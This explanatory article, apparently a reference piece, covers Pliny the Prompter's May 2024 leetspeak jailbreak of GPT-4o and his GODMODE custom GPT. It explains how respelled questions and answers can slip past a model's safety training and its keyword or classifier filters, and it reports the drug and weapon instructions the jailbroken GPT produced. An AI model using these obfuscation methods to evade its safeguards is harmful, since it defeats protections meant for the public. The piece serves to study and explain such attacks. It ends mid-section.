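# GPT-4o's May 2024 release and the GODMODE leetspeak jailbreak

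## GPT-4o, custom GPTs and ChatGPT's safeguards in May 2024

GPT-4o is a large language model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 13 May 2024. That afternoon Pliny the Prompter, a pseudonymous user on the social network X, posted a text that people could paste into ChatGPT to get past the new model's refusals. On 29 May he shared GODMODE GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT with such a text built in, and OpenAI removed it within hours.

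Both were jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a library trains its chatbot never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A reader asks outright for the murderer's name, and the chatbot refuses. If the reader then finds another wording that gets the chatbot to name the murderer, that wording is a jailbreak. The reader only typed a message, which anyone else can also type, and did not break into the library's computers or alter the chatbot.

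Leetspeak is spelling that replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols, as in "l33t" for "leet" or "l1br4ry" for "library". It dates from the computer bulletin boards of the 1980s, and its name comes from "elite". People used to leetspeak can read it almost as fast as ordinary spelling, but a simple program searching for "library" won't match "l1br4ry". Leetspeak becomes part of a jailbreak only when the spelling helps a forbidden request get an answer.

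### The model

The "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni". OpenAI's launch announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), describes a single neural network that accepts any mix of text, audio, images and video and produces text, audio and images. ChatGPT's earlier voice feature used three models in sequence, one to transcribe speech, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud, so the model that wrote the reply never received the speaker's tone. OpenAI said GPT-4o matched its earlier model GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, at half the price for developers.

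Most of GPT-4o's new capabilities, however, were not yet available. On 13 May the public could enter text and images and get text back, with audio to follow over the coming weeks and months. Anyone trying to jailbreak it that afternoon was working with a fast chatbot roughly as capable as GPT-4 Turbo.

GPT-4o had a new tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, the pieces a model processes. OpenAI reported that it reduced the token count of a short greeting from 145 to 33 in Gujarati and from 27 to 24 in English. The tokenizer also matters for leetspeak, because it determines which tokens the model receives when a word has digits in the middle.

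The larger change was in who could use a model of this class. On 13 May, OpenAI began giving GPT-4o to Plus and Team subscribers and, with a message limit, to free users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*, ChatGPT would switch free users back to the older GPT-3.5 once they reached the limit. More than a hundred million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, but access arrived in stages, so not all of them had GPT-4o on the first day.

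GPT-4o has since left ChatGPT, so nobody can now repeat either jailbreak on ChatGPT as it stood in May 2024. OpenAI first withdrew the model in August 2025 and then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), restored it for paying subscribers after users objected strongly. OpenAI withdrew it again on 13 February 2026, when by the company's count (2026) only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. Business, enterprise and education customers kept it inside custom GPTs until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers could still use it through the API, the interface that lets outside programs call OpenAI's models.

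### What stood between a request and an answer

ChatGPT had several safeguards, and they worked on different things at different moments.

The first safeguard is safety training, which is part of the model. OpenAI said it filtered GPT-4o's training data and refined the model's behaviour through post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. The finished model processes the whole conversation, including any instructions placed before it, and a refusal is one of the replies it can write. It refuses because of a tendency learned from examples, not because it looks up a list of banned requests, and only testing can show how far that tendency carries over to requests unlike the examples.

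A moderation classifier is a separate program that reads a user's message, the model's reply, or both, and estimates how likely the text is to fall into a disallowed category such as hate or violence. Operators can set the system to log the exchange, show a warning or block the text when the score is high. A classifier that reads replies can catch a bad answer even when the question looked innocent. OpenAI has offered developers a moderation classifier since 2022, but in the GPT-4o announcement it mentioned new safety systems only for voice and did not describe which text classifiers ran inside ChatGPT or what they blocked. The announcement therefore doesn't show how much ChatGPT relied on the model itself to stop bad text answers.

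Usage policies give reviewers a standard to apply, but they don't block anything by themselves. OpenAI reissued its policies on 10 January 2024, and Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, summarised the new version as three lists: prohibitions for everyone, prohibitions for people who build on OpenAI's models, and restrictions on what builders may market in its store. For example, builders could not misrepresent their product's purpose or ask users for sensitive identifiers. The penalties Bai quoted for builders were warnings, limits on sharing, and exclusion from the store or from its payments.

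In account enforcement, OpenAI's staff and systems impose such penalties based on evidence about an account or a product, such as a user's report, a series of flagged messages or a social media post. OpenAI's terms of use also allow it to suspend or close an account. Enforcement usually comes after the misuse has occurred. It can remove a shared chatbot for all users at once, but it doesn't change the underlying model.

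OpenAI had also tested GPT-4o before release. More than 70 outside experts took part in red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. OpenAI described their task as identifying risks that the newly added modalities introduced or made worse, and plain text was not one of those modalities. OpenAI had been testing text on earlier models for years and may also have tested it on GPT-4o, but the published account contains little information about that testing.

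The same announcement included a scorecard under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its scheme for rating dangerous capabilities. GPT-4o scored "medium" for persuasion and "low" for cybersecurity, for autonomy, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, both before and after safety measures. The ratings before safety measures are relevant to jailbreaks because a jailbroken model is roughly one whose refusals have stopped working, and because OpenAI's testers had used special prompts and extra training to draw out what the model could do. By the company's estimate, then, a complete jailbreak of GPT-4o would expose nothing above medium risk in those four areas. The estimate does not cover the more ordinary harms that refusals also guard against, such as harassment and fraud.

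### Custom GPTs and the store

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user configures for some purpose and can share with others. OpenAI announced the feature on 6 November 2023. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023), many keen users had kept lists of carefully written prompts and copied them into ChatGPT by hand, which a custom GPT would now do for them. Within about two weeks in May 2024, jailbreaks similarly went from text that users had to paste in to a chatbot that needed no pasting.

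Building a custom GPT takes no programming. The builder writes instructions in ordinary language, which the model reads before the user's first message and normally gives more weight than the user's messages. The builder can also upload files, switch on tools such as web search or image generation, and define "actions", which connect the GPT to outside services. OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* also lists conversation starters, which are sample questions shown to visitors. For a chess tutor, the builder might write "Explain the rules to an eight-year-old, one piece at a time", attach a rulebook, and offer "How does the knight move?" as a starter.

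A custom GPT runs on an existing OpenAI model. In *Exploring GPTs*, written a week after GPTs launched, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) said he first took them for "ChatGPT in a trench coat", a wrapper around standard GPT-4 with some ready-made prompts, but that the combination of features had begun to look like more than that. His first impression was right in that builders don't train a new model. When OpenAI retires a model, it moves the GPTs that ran on it, with their instructions, to a similar current one. Any safety training is already in the model before the builder writes instructions, and those instructions can only work on the model as trained.

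People who open a GPT see its description and conversation starters, and can begin typing without reading or understanding its instructions. ChatGPT does not show builders the conversations that people have with their GPTs.

A builder could keep a GPT private, share it with anyone who had the link, or save it for "Everyone". Only the last setting made it eligible for the GPT Store, a searchable catalogue with leaderboards and categories. OpenAI had promised the store for November 2023. It opened on 10 January 2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches GPT Store, Review System, Management Tools*. A listing also required a verified builder profile, with either a name or a website that OpenAI had confirmed.

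OpenAI described its review of GPTs only in general terms. In November 2023 it described new systems to check GPTs against its usage policies, which aimed to stop users from sharing harmful ones, and a button for reporting a GPT from its shared page. *Introducing the GPT Store* promised a new review process for the store that combined human and automated review. Neither post explained how OpenAI would handle a GPT shared only by link. The stated aim of preventing harmful sharing would cover it, but the profile requirement applied only to store listings, and OpenAI did not commit to having a person look at a link-shared GPT before strangers could open it. The posts promised no particular check for GPTs that builders kept private.

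Human reviewers are unlikely to have checked every GPT thoroughly, because users made more than 3 million of them in the two months before the store opened, or about 50,000 a day.

### Who could open a custom GPT on 29 May

At first only paying customers could use custom GPTs. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI listed GPTs and the GPT Store among the features that free accounts would receive "over the coming weeks". On 29 May, the day Pliny shared GODMODE GPT, OpenAI announced on X that all free users could now use GPTs, along with browsing, data analysis and file uploads. Tom's Guide reproduced the post in *ChatGPT free just got a huge upgrade* (2024).

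In India, *OpenAI makes ChatGPT-4o's advanced tools available to users in free tier* (Shivam, 2024) dated the announcement to 30 May. Time zones probably account for the difference. If both dates are right locally, the post went up after 11.30 in the morning in San Francisco, when 30 May began in India. This inference from two datelines does not settle whether the post came before or after GODMODE GPT. The order may not matter much, because OpenAI had been extending the features in stages, and some free users could well have had custom GPTs before the company announced that all of them did.

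A shared GPT could therefore have reached at least ChatGPT's paying subscribers that day, and possibly well over a hundred million weekly users. This range doesn't measure how many people opened any particular GPT. Free users had to sign in and, according to Tom's Guide, could send about ten GPT-4o messages at a time before ChatGPT reverted to GPT-3.5. They could use custom GPTs but not build them, so anyone who wanted to make and share a copy of one needed a paid account.

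### Custom GPTs in late 2026

OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs. Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati* (2026) reported that by mid-September 2026, free and paid personal accounts could no longer create or publish GPTs. Most enterprise customers lost the ability to create them on 26 October. Existing GPTs stay usable until the standard retirement date of 11 December 2026, or until 11 February 2027 for workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and for some others with approval.

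Their replacement is the plugin, a package of reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps that a user adds to ordinary ChatGPT. enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026), reporting on OpenAI's notice to users, described two ways builders can still share their work. They can submit a plugin to a public directory, where OpenAI reviews submissions and may reject them, or download it as a ZIP file and send it directly to other people, who load it themselves.

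## What happened between 13 and 29 May 2024

OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10.30 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 13 May 2024. About four hours later, at 2.29 p.m., Pliny posted the launch-day prompt, a jailbreak for users to paste into ChatGPT, on his X account, @elder_plinius. Both times come from VentureBeat (2024), a technology news site that later interviewed him. Pliny shared GODMODE GPT on Wednesday 29 May.

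The launch-day prompt and GODMODE GPT are easy to confuse. Pliny made both, both worked on GPT-4o, and leetspeak appeared in both. The phrase "within hours" also fits both, because Pliny took hours to jailbreak the new model and OpenAI took hours to remove the custom GPT. Press coverage adds to the confusion, because VentureBeat wrote about the launch-day prompt without mentioning GODMODE GPT, and the outlets that covered GODMODE GPT left out the launch-day prompt.

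### The launch-day prompt

VentureBeat called the prompt relatively simple, if obscure. Its instructions included answering in leetspeak. VentureBeat reported that once a user had entered the prompt, ChatGPT would write explicit song lyrics and attempt a diagnosis from an uploaded X-ray.

These examples are fairly mild. The lyrics might offend someone, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient who believed it, but neither is as serious as the drug and weapon recipes in the GODMODE GPT screenshots. VentureBeat did not say whether its own reporter had tried the prompt or had taken the examples from Pliny. The examples are an independent check only if a reporter tried the prompt; otherwise they are Pliny's claims about his own work.

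VentureBeat reported that the prompt worked until OpenAI patched it, but did not say when that happened. Pliny said in the same article that nobody had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the launch-day prompt still worked when he shared GODMODE GPT.

### Pliny the Prompter

VentureBeat interviewed Pliny by direct message on X, agreed not to ask for his real name, and printed the exchange verbatim, so most of what follows is his own account. He took his pseudonym from Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist and admiral who died after sailing towards the eruption of Vesuvius. He said it was also the name of one of his favourite beers. He said he had been jailbreaking language models for about nine months and had never jailbroken anything before that. He earned his living from contract work, including some red teaming.

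He had jailbroken other models before GPT-4o, and VentureBeat credited him with getting past the restrictions on Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Phi. Besides jailbreaking, he listed among his skills leaking system prompts (getting a chatbot to reveal the text its operator placed ahead of the conversation) and prompt injection (putting instructions into material that a model will read, such as a file). He usually tested whether a new model was open to role-play, how it wrote poems and songs, and whether it could translate between languages or encode and decode text, so his interest in altered text predated GPT-4o.

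He also ran a Discord community called BASI PROMPT1NG, where people who jailbreak models shared their methods. Pliny said its ultimate goal was to help bring about "Benevolent ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which is probably where "BASI" comes from.

VentureBeat dated the community to May 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the interview. Nine months before the interview would be August 2023 at the earliest, and Pliny said the first members were friends on Twitter (now X) who had found him through his early posts about prompts. He also recalled that members challenged one another to leak custom GPTs in the early days, but OpenAI did not announce custom GPTs until November 2023. The community probably started later than VentureBeat thought, unless Pliny was conflating events from different months. Either way, he seems to have spent some time taking apart other people's custom GPTs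 before he shared GODMODE GPT.

Pliny jailbroke models partly because he disliked being told that he couldn't do something, and finding a new jailbreak felt to him like a victory over the researchers and money on the other side. He also wanted people to see what current models could do, and to realise that guardrails and content filters were "relatively fruitless endeavors". He thought refusals deprived users of useful things such as humour, songs, and medical and financial analysis. VentureBeat's two examples from launch day, the lyrics and the X-ray, closely match that list. He also argued that taking off the models' "chains" would serve transparency and freedom of information, and would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely.

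VentureBeat asked how he would respond to people who considered jailbreaking dangerous or unethical. He said it was the opposite, because responsible red teaming offered the best chance of finding harmful weaknesses and patching them before they got out of hand. He believed most AI companies saw publishing jailbreaks as a public service and knew he was helping them do their job. He said that companies that had contacted him had been "quite impressed", and that he had received warnings but no provider had ever banned him. VentureBeat did not include a response from any of the companies.

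These views are in some tension, because if guardrails are mostly futile, finding holes in them for companies to patch seems futile too. Perhaps Pliny thought a public jailbreak was useful because either the company would fix the fault or everyone would learn that it couldn't. He did not say so, and the interviewer did not press him on it.

Asked which models were hardest to jailbreak, Pliny named those that accept only limited input, such as voice, and those with strict filters that wipe the whole conversation, such as DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot. He put GPT-4o among the easiest. OpenAI had not said which moderation classifiers ran on text inside ChatGPT, but his answer suggests that whatever ran there hindered him less than Copilot's filter did. This is weak evidence, because it is one person's impression and he gave no numbers.

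### GODMODE GPT

Pliny made GODMODE GPT with OpenAI's editor for custom GPTs and announced it on X, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024). In the announcement, he offered everyone an "out-of-the-box liberated ChatGPT" and said AI was always meant to be free. TweakTown's *Hacker releases jailbroken version of ChatGPT called 'Godmode GPT'* also covered the announcement.

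Pliny claimed that the built-in jailbreak got around "most guardrails", but some of the coverage went further. Tom's Hardware wrote that the GPT bypassed all of the model's restrictions, and TweakTown wrote that, according to Pliny, it had no guardrails at all. Neither outlet reported a test of which guardrails remained.

With the announcement, he posted screenshots of the GPT giving instructions for making methamphetamine and for making napalm from household items. In the methamphetamine example, both the user's question and the reply were in altered spelling, with the reply in leetspeak. In VentureBeat's account of launch day, the demand for leetspeak applied to the answers. The difference could matter because the model has to interpret the question, while an output filter might check the reply.

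Tom's Hardware noted that some red teamers aim to help companies find weak points, but suggested that GODMODE GPT might reflect the view that every AI tool should be unlocked for every user. The wording of the announcement fits that reading, since Pliny was offering people a product. Security researchers who find a fault often tell the manufacturer before publishing. Pliny called himself a white hat, a hacker who looks for weaknesses with good intentions, but the coverage of GODMODE GPT contains no sign that he told OpenAI in advance.

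OpenAI removed the GPT a few hours after he posted it, according to Tom's Hardware, which did not give the time of either event. A writer at BGR, a consumer technology site, tried to open it while preparing an article and found it was no longer available.

It is also unclear what drew OpenAI's attention. Tom's Hardware reported that the post went moderately viral, the technology news site Futurism then covered it, and OpenAI then took the GPT down. But Futurism's report included a statement from OpenAI that it had already acted. Futurism may have published first and added the statement later, or OpenAI may have acted when Futurism's reporters got in touch. A user complaint or an automated check could also have alerted OpenAI before Futurism did.

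### How far the evidence goes

Pliny's screenshots are the most detailed evidence but the least independent. They show specific questions and the GPT's replies, so a reader can see that it did not simply refuse. But Pliny chose which exchanges to post and had an incentive to leave out failures. The screenshots also don't show how many attempts each answer took. Pliny told VentureBeat that when people complained that one of his prompts had stopped working, he could usually get it working again with a few retries or small changes of wording. This is a reason to doubt that any of his jailbreaks worked every time.

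Futurism's reporters tried GODMODE GPT themselves while it was still online. They asked for help with making LSD and hot-wiring a car, and the GPT helped with both. BGR quotes Futurism as calling the first attempt "a resounding success", but prints the drug's name as "LCS", almost certainly a misprint. The Futurism report's headline and main findings appear in *Hacker Releases Jailbroken "Godmode" Version of ChatGPT* (2024), a summary on the news aggregator Best of AI that gives the date as 31 May.

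The people who ran these tests had not built the GPT and had no need for it to work, so their results make it very unlikely that Pliny faked his own or that the GPT worked only for him. The LSD request is probably the stronger test, because it is hard to imagine ordinary ChatGPT agreeing to it, whereas a chatbot's answer about hot-wiring might depend more on how the person asks.

Two successes are still not many. They don't give an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack produces a disallowed answer, because that would take a fixed set of requests and a count of the failures. BGR and Best of AI, which relay the tests, also leave out three details that would help in judging them:

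- how many times the reporters tried each question
- whether they used ordinary spelling or leetspeak
- whether they put the same questions to ChatGPT without the custom GPT

The last of these is a control. Without it, a reader has to assume that ordinary ChatGPT would have refused.

Nobody reported checking whether the instructions were correct. A wrong answer still counts as a successful jailbreak, but harm depends much more on whether the answer is right and whether the person could have found it anyway. BGR's writer thought people could probably find this kind of information online without a chatbot, though it would take them longer.

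OpenAI spokesperson Colleen Rize told Futurism that the company knew about the GPT and had "taken action due to a violation of our policies". This confirms that the GPT existed and that OpenAI judged it to be against the rules, but it does not confirm any of the outputs. A custom GPT that advertises a built-in jailbreak could break a policy whether or not the jailbreak works, so OpenAI could have removed it based on the announcement alone.

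"Taken action" is also vague. OpenAI's help page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, which may have changed since May 2024, lists stopping a GPT's distribution as one possible action, after which the builder can edit the GPT or appeal. OpenAI reserves bans on builders for a very limited set of cases. Users lost access to GODMODE GPT, so OpenAI at least stopped its distribution. Pliny's remark that no provider had banned him doesn't show whether he faced any other penalty for GODMODE GPT, because the interview doesn't cover that.

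OpenAI did not explain how the jailbreak worked. Tom's Hardware reported that Futurism asked whether leetspeak was a way around ChatGPT's guardrails and received no response. This seems to conflict with Rize's statement, but OpenAI may have answered the question about the GPT and ignored the one about leetspeak, or Tom's Hardware may have used a version of the Futurism report without the statement.

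There is good reason to believe that GODMODE GPT worked on at least a few requests that ChatGPT would normally refuse. It is much less certain how often it worked and on what range of requests.

### What is not known

The largest gap is the builder instructions, which none of the outlets that covered GODMODE GPT published in full. Pliny said only that the GPT contained a jailbreak prompt. He may have reused the launch-day prompt, adapted it or written a new one, and the use of leetspeak in both is not enough to tell which. OpenAI presumably had the text, since it hosted the GPT, but its statement gave no details.

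The number of people who used the GPT is also unknown. Tom's Hardware called the X post that linked to it "moderately viral", but many people who see a post never open its link. If the GPT was online for a few hours, anywhere from a handful of followers to many thousands of people could have used it.

Pliny may have listed GODMODE GPT in the GPT Store or shared it only by link. BGR's writer remarked in passing that Pliny must have known it would not last long "in the GPT Store", but cited no listing or store page. The announcement on X doesn't show which he did, since a builder can post a link either way. If Pliny did list GODMODE GPT in the store, it had passed whatever review OpenAI applied there.

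Nobody has shown that leetspeak caused the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware thought the GPT seemed to work by using leetspeak, but added that Pliny might simply enjoy leetspeak and have broken the barriers some other way. Best of AI's summary also calls the exact method unclear. Pliny's Discord server gives this doubt some support, because he or someone in the community spelled "PROMPT1NG" with a digit where there was no filter to get past. Leetspeak is partly a matter of style for people in this scene, so finding it in a jailbreak doesn't prove that it helped the jailbreak succeed.

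To measure how the leetspeak affected refusals, someone would have had to run the same builder instructions with and without it, ask both versions the same questions many times, and compare how often each refused. No such comparison appeared in the coverage, and OpenAI removed GODMODE GPT before outsiders had much time to try one.

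## How altered spelling can get past a model and its filters

Obfuscated text has an unusual surface form, but a reader can still recover its meaning. The definition does not depend on the writer's motive, so a hurried message full of typing errors also counts.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) sorts disguises by how much of the text they change. Leetspeak and Morse code replace single characters, Pig Latin alters whole words, and translation replaces the entire message. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) takes its categories from linguistics. It classes leetspeak, Base64 and transliteration into a foreign script as "orthographic" techniques because they change how words are written. Disguises also vary greatly in who can read the result, which matters for a jailbreak.

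| Kind | "library" becomes | Can a person read it? | Can a large model read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak | l1br4ry | Yes, with a little practice | Usually |
| Cipher (ROT13) | yvoenel | Only by working it out | GPT-4 often could not in 2023 |
| Encoding (Base64) | bGlicmFyeQ== | Not without a decoder | GPT-4 could in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not |
| Look-alike characters | librаry, with a Cyrillic "а" | Yes, without noticing the change | Usually |
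| Typing error | libary | Yes | Usually |
| Translation | biblioteca | Yes, if they know Spanish | Yes, in widely used languages |

ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and Base64 turns every three bytes of data into four characters. A short program can reverse either of them exactly. Leetspeak has no fixed rule because writers choose which letters to swap. A "1" can stand for "i" or "l", so the reader has to guess which from the rest of the word.

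People are good at guessing altered words. *Breaking the boundaries*, a paper on how people recognise printed words, describes an earlier experiment in which people responded faster to MATERIAL when M4T3R14L appeared briefly before it than when a control string did.

Look-alike characters cause the opposite problem, because a person sees nothing odd but the computer receives a different character code. Translation fits the list least well, since a Spanish sentence is ordinary text to anyone who reads Spanish. It belongs there only because a developer's safety training and filters may cover some languages better than others.

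How hard an encoding is for a person to decode is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. A person with a pencil can undo ROT13 much faster than Base64, but Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 was far better at Base64, probably because its training data contained more of it.

### From "doctor" to "d0ct0r"

GPT models receive text as tokens. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows the sentence "tiktoken is great!" split into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Common words tend to have their own token, while rarer ones are split into pieces. The model looks up a learned set of numbers for each token and works from those, so it never handles the letters directly.

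GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps "doctor" as one token but splits the typo "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", according to *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025).

The leetspeak spelling "d0ct0r" breaks up further. The tokenizer first cuts text into chunks, and it never forms a token across a cut. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-4o's cutting rule, which puts letters and digits in separate chunks, with at most three digits per chunk. "d0ct0r" therefore becomes at least five tokens ("d", "0", "ct", "0" and "r"), none of which has any particular connection with medicine.

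*Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) explains that the same rule groups digits from the left, so "1337", the all-digit spelling of "leet", becomes "133" and "7". A punctuation mark can stay attached to the letters after it, so "ca$h" splits into only two chunks, "ca" and "$h".

Small edits like these change the model's input more than their size suggests. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) found that changing one character disturbs the token sequence far more than deleting a whole word, because the tokenizer has to split the surrounding word into tokens again.

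### How a model recovers the word

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, each of which updates an internal representation of the text. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) examined whether these layers put broken words back together. They split words that normally have one token, such as "cats", into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts", and fed the pieces to the model Llama2-7B. By the middle layers, the representation of the last piece matched the original word more than 80 per cent of the time. When they instead added typing errors by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter, the figure was about 40 per cent.

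Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether models need the reassembled words or merely produce them. They gave three models quiz questions with every character as a separate token, and again found whole words in the internal representations. Then they subtracted the part of the representation that corresponded to each word. Accuracy fell sharply when they subtracted it from the early layers onwards, but hardly changed when they started in the late layers, so the models evidently relied on the rebuilt words to understand the question.

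The drop in scores varied widely between models. With single-character tokens, Gemma-2-9B's scores on four quizzes fell by 3.5 to 7.8 percentage points, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B's fell by more than 30 on each.

These experiments did not use leetspeak. Yang and colleagues kept every letter and changed only where the text was split, whereas leetspeak also replaces letters, so Kaplan and colleagues' result for typing errors is probably the closer comparison. Leetspeak has an advantage over random errors because its substitutions are conventional and people have posted it online for decades, so a large model's training data probably includes many of the spellings. The rest of the sentence also helps a model interpret an altered word, as it helps a human reader.

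The evidence on large models is somewhat mixed. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 small models that differed only in their tokenizers and tested them on easy questions with altered text. They measured losses relative to each model's score on clean text, so a 20 per cent loss would lower a score of 90 to 72. The model with GPT-4o's tokenizer lost 24 per cent on English typing errors and 14 per cent on look-alike characters. It lost 15 per cent on scanning errors such as "0" for "O" and "1" for "I", the test most like leetspeak. It lost between 47 and 70 per cent on decorative letters, such as circled or double-struck ones. This model was not GPT-4o and had only about a billion parameters, but bigger models in their tests did only modestly better.

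By contrast, *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) summarises earlier comparisons in which GPT-4 handled misspelling better than the other models and approached human ability. Training may explain part of the difference, because Altıntaş and colleagues designed their test for base models, which have had no post-training. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that base models given single-character tokens produced garbled text, and that coherent replies appeared only after the stage of post-training in which a model learns from example conversations.

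Pliny's methamphetamine screenshot is also direct evidence that GPT-4o could read altered spelling, since the question was written that way and the reply was on topic.

### The argument for why respelling works

The usual explanation of a leetspeak jailbreak has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model can read the respelled request.
2. Its safety training did not cover requests in that form, so it has little tendency to refuse them.
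3. Any filters around the model read the text less well than the model does, and let it through.
4. Therefore the model answers and the user sees the answer.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If the model can't read the request, its reply will be irrelevant. Wei and colleagues scored such replies as "unclear", separately from refusals and successful jailbreaks. If the model's tendency to refuse carries over to the new spelling, it will refuse. If a filter reads the text as well as the model does, it can block the exchange.

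Wei and colleagues called the combination of the first two premises mismatched generalisation. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from an enormous and varied body of text and picks up many abilities that nobody set out to teach it. Safety training comes later and uses a smaller, less varied set of examples. The model can therefore understand and follow some kinds of input that it has not learned to refuse, and it responds to them as though the safety training had not happened.

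Wei and colleagues' clearest example was Base64. GPT-4 had evidently learned to follow instructions written in it, presumably because the encoding is common on the web, but its trainers are unlikely to have written many dangerous requests in Base64 and taught the model to refuse them. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the same messages, which protected it. Because the weakness appeared only once a model was capable enough to read Base64, the researchers argued that making models larger would not remove it and might make it worse.

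OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their safety data, so Wei and colleagues could not check what the training had covered, and they acknowledged that their confirmation of this was indirect. They also proposed a separate failure, competing objectives, in which following instructions conflicts with refusing. A jailbreak may exploit both failures.

### Why leetspeak is a weaker case than Base64

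The premise about safety training is much more doubtful for leetspeak. People use leetspeak in forums, games and usernames, and anyone trying to provoke a chatbot is likely to try it early. Developers draw on such attempts when they write safety examples, so GPT-4o's training data may well have included leetspeak. OpenAI also had specific notice, because Wei and colleagues named leetspeak in their 2023 paper and sent the company their preliminary results before publishing.

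The research on word recovery gives another reason for doubt. If the model turns "d0ct0r" back into something close to "doctor" in its early layers, its later layers receive nearly the same input as they would for ordinary spelling. A learned refusal that depends on meaning should then still work when a forbidden request is written in leetspeak.

However, recovery is incomplete. Kaplan and colleagues' figure of 40 per cent leaves many misspelled words that never closely matched the original at that point in the model. A model might get the gist of a sentence from context while the words that usually prompt a refusal are only weakly represented. This mechanism is a guess, and none of the experiments on word recovery measured refusals.

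Safety examples of leetspeak with one letter swapped in a sentence may not teach a model to refuse leetspeak with most of the letters swapped. Heavier respelling also makes the text harder to read, so the jailbreaker needs a level that the model can still understand but has not learned to refuse. It is unclear whether GPT-4o had such a level for leetspeak alone, since leetspeak by itself rarely worked in Wei and colleagues' tests of earlier models.

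### How different safeguards fail

A keyword list is the easiest filter to defeat because it matches only exact spellings. The operator can add respelled versions such as "l1br4ry", but one word can have many. If four letters in "library" each have one possible substitute, the word has 16 spellings, and with two substitutes for each it has 81. Alternatively, the filter can change digits back into letters before it checks. Password-cracking programs already have rules for such swaps, so the common ones are well known, but the filter still has to determine what "1" stands for and avoid altering real numbers.

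A moderation classifier trained on examples fails more gradually, because respelling may lower a text's score without bringing it to zero. A message with two altered words among thirty ordinary ones still contains many clues, but it gets through if its score falls below the operator's threshold for acting. Classifiers are often smaller than the models they protect, because they have to check every message without using much compute, and a smaller model is likely to be worse at reading leetspeak. A classifier could also flag a harmless message because odd spelling was common among the abusive examples in its training data.

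The model's own refusal fails in a different way, because the model can interpret a request with altered spelling correctly and still answer it. To prevent this, its tendency to refuse must extend to altered spellings. Improving its ability to read them would not help.

Wei and colleagues proposed "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot recognise a dangerous question or answer written in it. They added that people who label training examples may also struggle with heavily disguised text unless they have help, which would leave gaps in the safety data. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025), a single-author study that included GPT-4o, similarly reported that safeguards could be weaker when models recovered disguised meaning better, though it found counterexamples.

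The principle is persuasive for filters that must accept every kind of input, but it seems too strong for other filters. A filter can be less capable than the model and still be safe if it blocks whatever it can't read. A homework helper for children could reject Base64 without losing much. The same rule would block more legitimate use of a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, since programmers have good reasons to paste encoded text into it.

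A safeguard can still fail even if it reads text as well as the model does. In mismatched generalisation, the model understands a form of text that its own safety training doesn't cover. For a safeguard to be "as sophisticated" as the model, its training therefore has to cover as many forms of text as the model can handle, which is much harder to check than whether a filter can decode a message.

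### Respelled questions and respelled answers

A user can respell the question (input obfuscation), ask for a respelled answer (output obfuscation), or do both.

If a user respells a question, a keyword list or classifier that checks the user's message may miss it. The model may also fail to refuse because the request looks unlike the examples in its safety training. If the model answers in ordinary English, a filter on its replies can still check the answer as usual.

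Asking for a respelled answer disguises the text that an output filter checks, though the question itself stays readable. It may also affect the model, which writes its reply one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. Refusals usually open with familiar phrases in standard spelling, so an instruction to use unusual spelling could make those openings less likely.

Wei and colleagues used Base64 to test the effects of encoding the question and encoding the answer separately. They reported that encoding the question mattered more, and that encoding both was by far the most effective. Their figures support the claim about the combination much better than the ranking. On GPT-4, their published rates work out to three successes in 32 requests with only the question encoded, two with only the answer encoded, 11 with both and one with neither. On Claude v1.3, encoding only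 the answer did slightly better than encoding only the question, with one success against none. They concluded from the benefit of encoded answers that the opening of a reply influences whether the model refuses.

Both of Pliny's jailbreaks involved leetspeak answers, which could have helped to get past an output filter if ChatGPT had one that blocked text. If it had none, any benefit from the spelling must have come from its effect on the model. Leetspeak would also have done little to hide an answer from OpenAI's staff, who could read it almost as easily as ordinary text, whereas they would have needed a decoder to read Base64.

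### Two hard cases

Suppose someone asks the library's chatbot, "wat tiem dose teh libary opne on satruday". Nearly every word is misspelled, and a program that measured only how unusual the spelling was might rate this as more suspicious than careful leetspeak. But the question is harmless, and the model can work out what it means and give the opening hours.

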